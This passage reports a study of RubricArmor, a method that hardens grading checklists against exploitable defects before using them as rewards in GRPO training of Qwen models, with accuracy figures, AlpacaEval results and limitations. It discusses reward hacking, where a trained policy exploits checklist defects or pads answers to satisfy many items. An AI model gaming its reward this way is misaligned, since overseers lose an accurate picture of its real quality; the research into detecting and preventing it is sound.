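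Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the checklists by measuring how often they gave the better of two answers a higher score. Checklists that a model wrote in one go did so 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an actual answer. The checklists grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 items on one benchmark, so the gain came from better items rather than more of them.

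They then trained three models with GRPO on 2,000 real user requests. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Policy | Untrained | Checklist written in one go | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.62 | 18.18 | 22.84 | 24.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.93 | 30.24 | 32.38 | 33.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.95 | 41.73 | 42.15 | 42.43 |

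RubricArmor came first with all three policies, though its lead on Qwen3-4B is too small to mean much. It requires several rounds of model calls per checklist, but only once, before training. The checklist then stays fixed, so the policy may still find a defect that the attacker missed. The judge that confirms defects can also be wrong, and its mistakes end up in the checklist. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their evidence about reward hacking indirect, because it is based on the gains that remain after correcting for length and style.

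These results also qualify the Scale AI finding by showing that checklist training doesn't always produce answers that a judge without the checklist rates lower. Such a judge rated the trained models above the untrained ones, even when the checklist was a simple one written in one go. The correction for length may explain part of the difference. The number of checklist items may explain more, since RubricHub's medical checklists average about 30 and these had only four or five. A policy can satisfy five items in a short answer, but a list of thirty encourages it to keep adding material. Training the same policy on short and long checklists for the same questions would test this directly.
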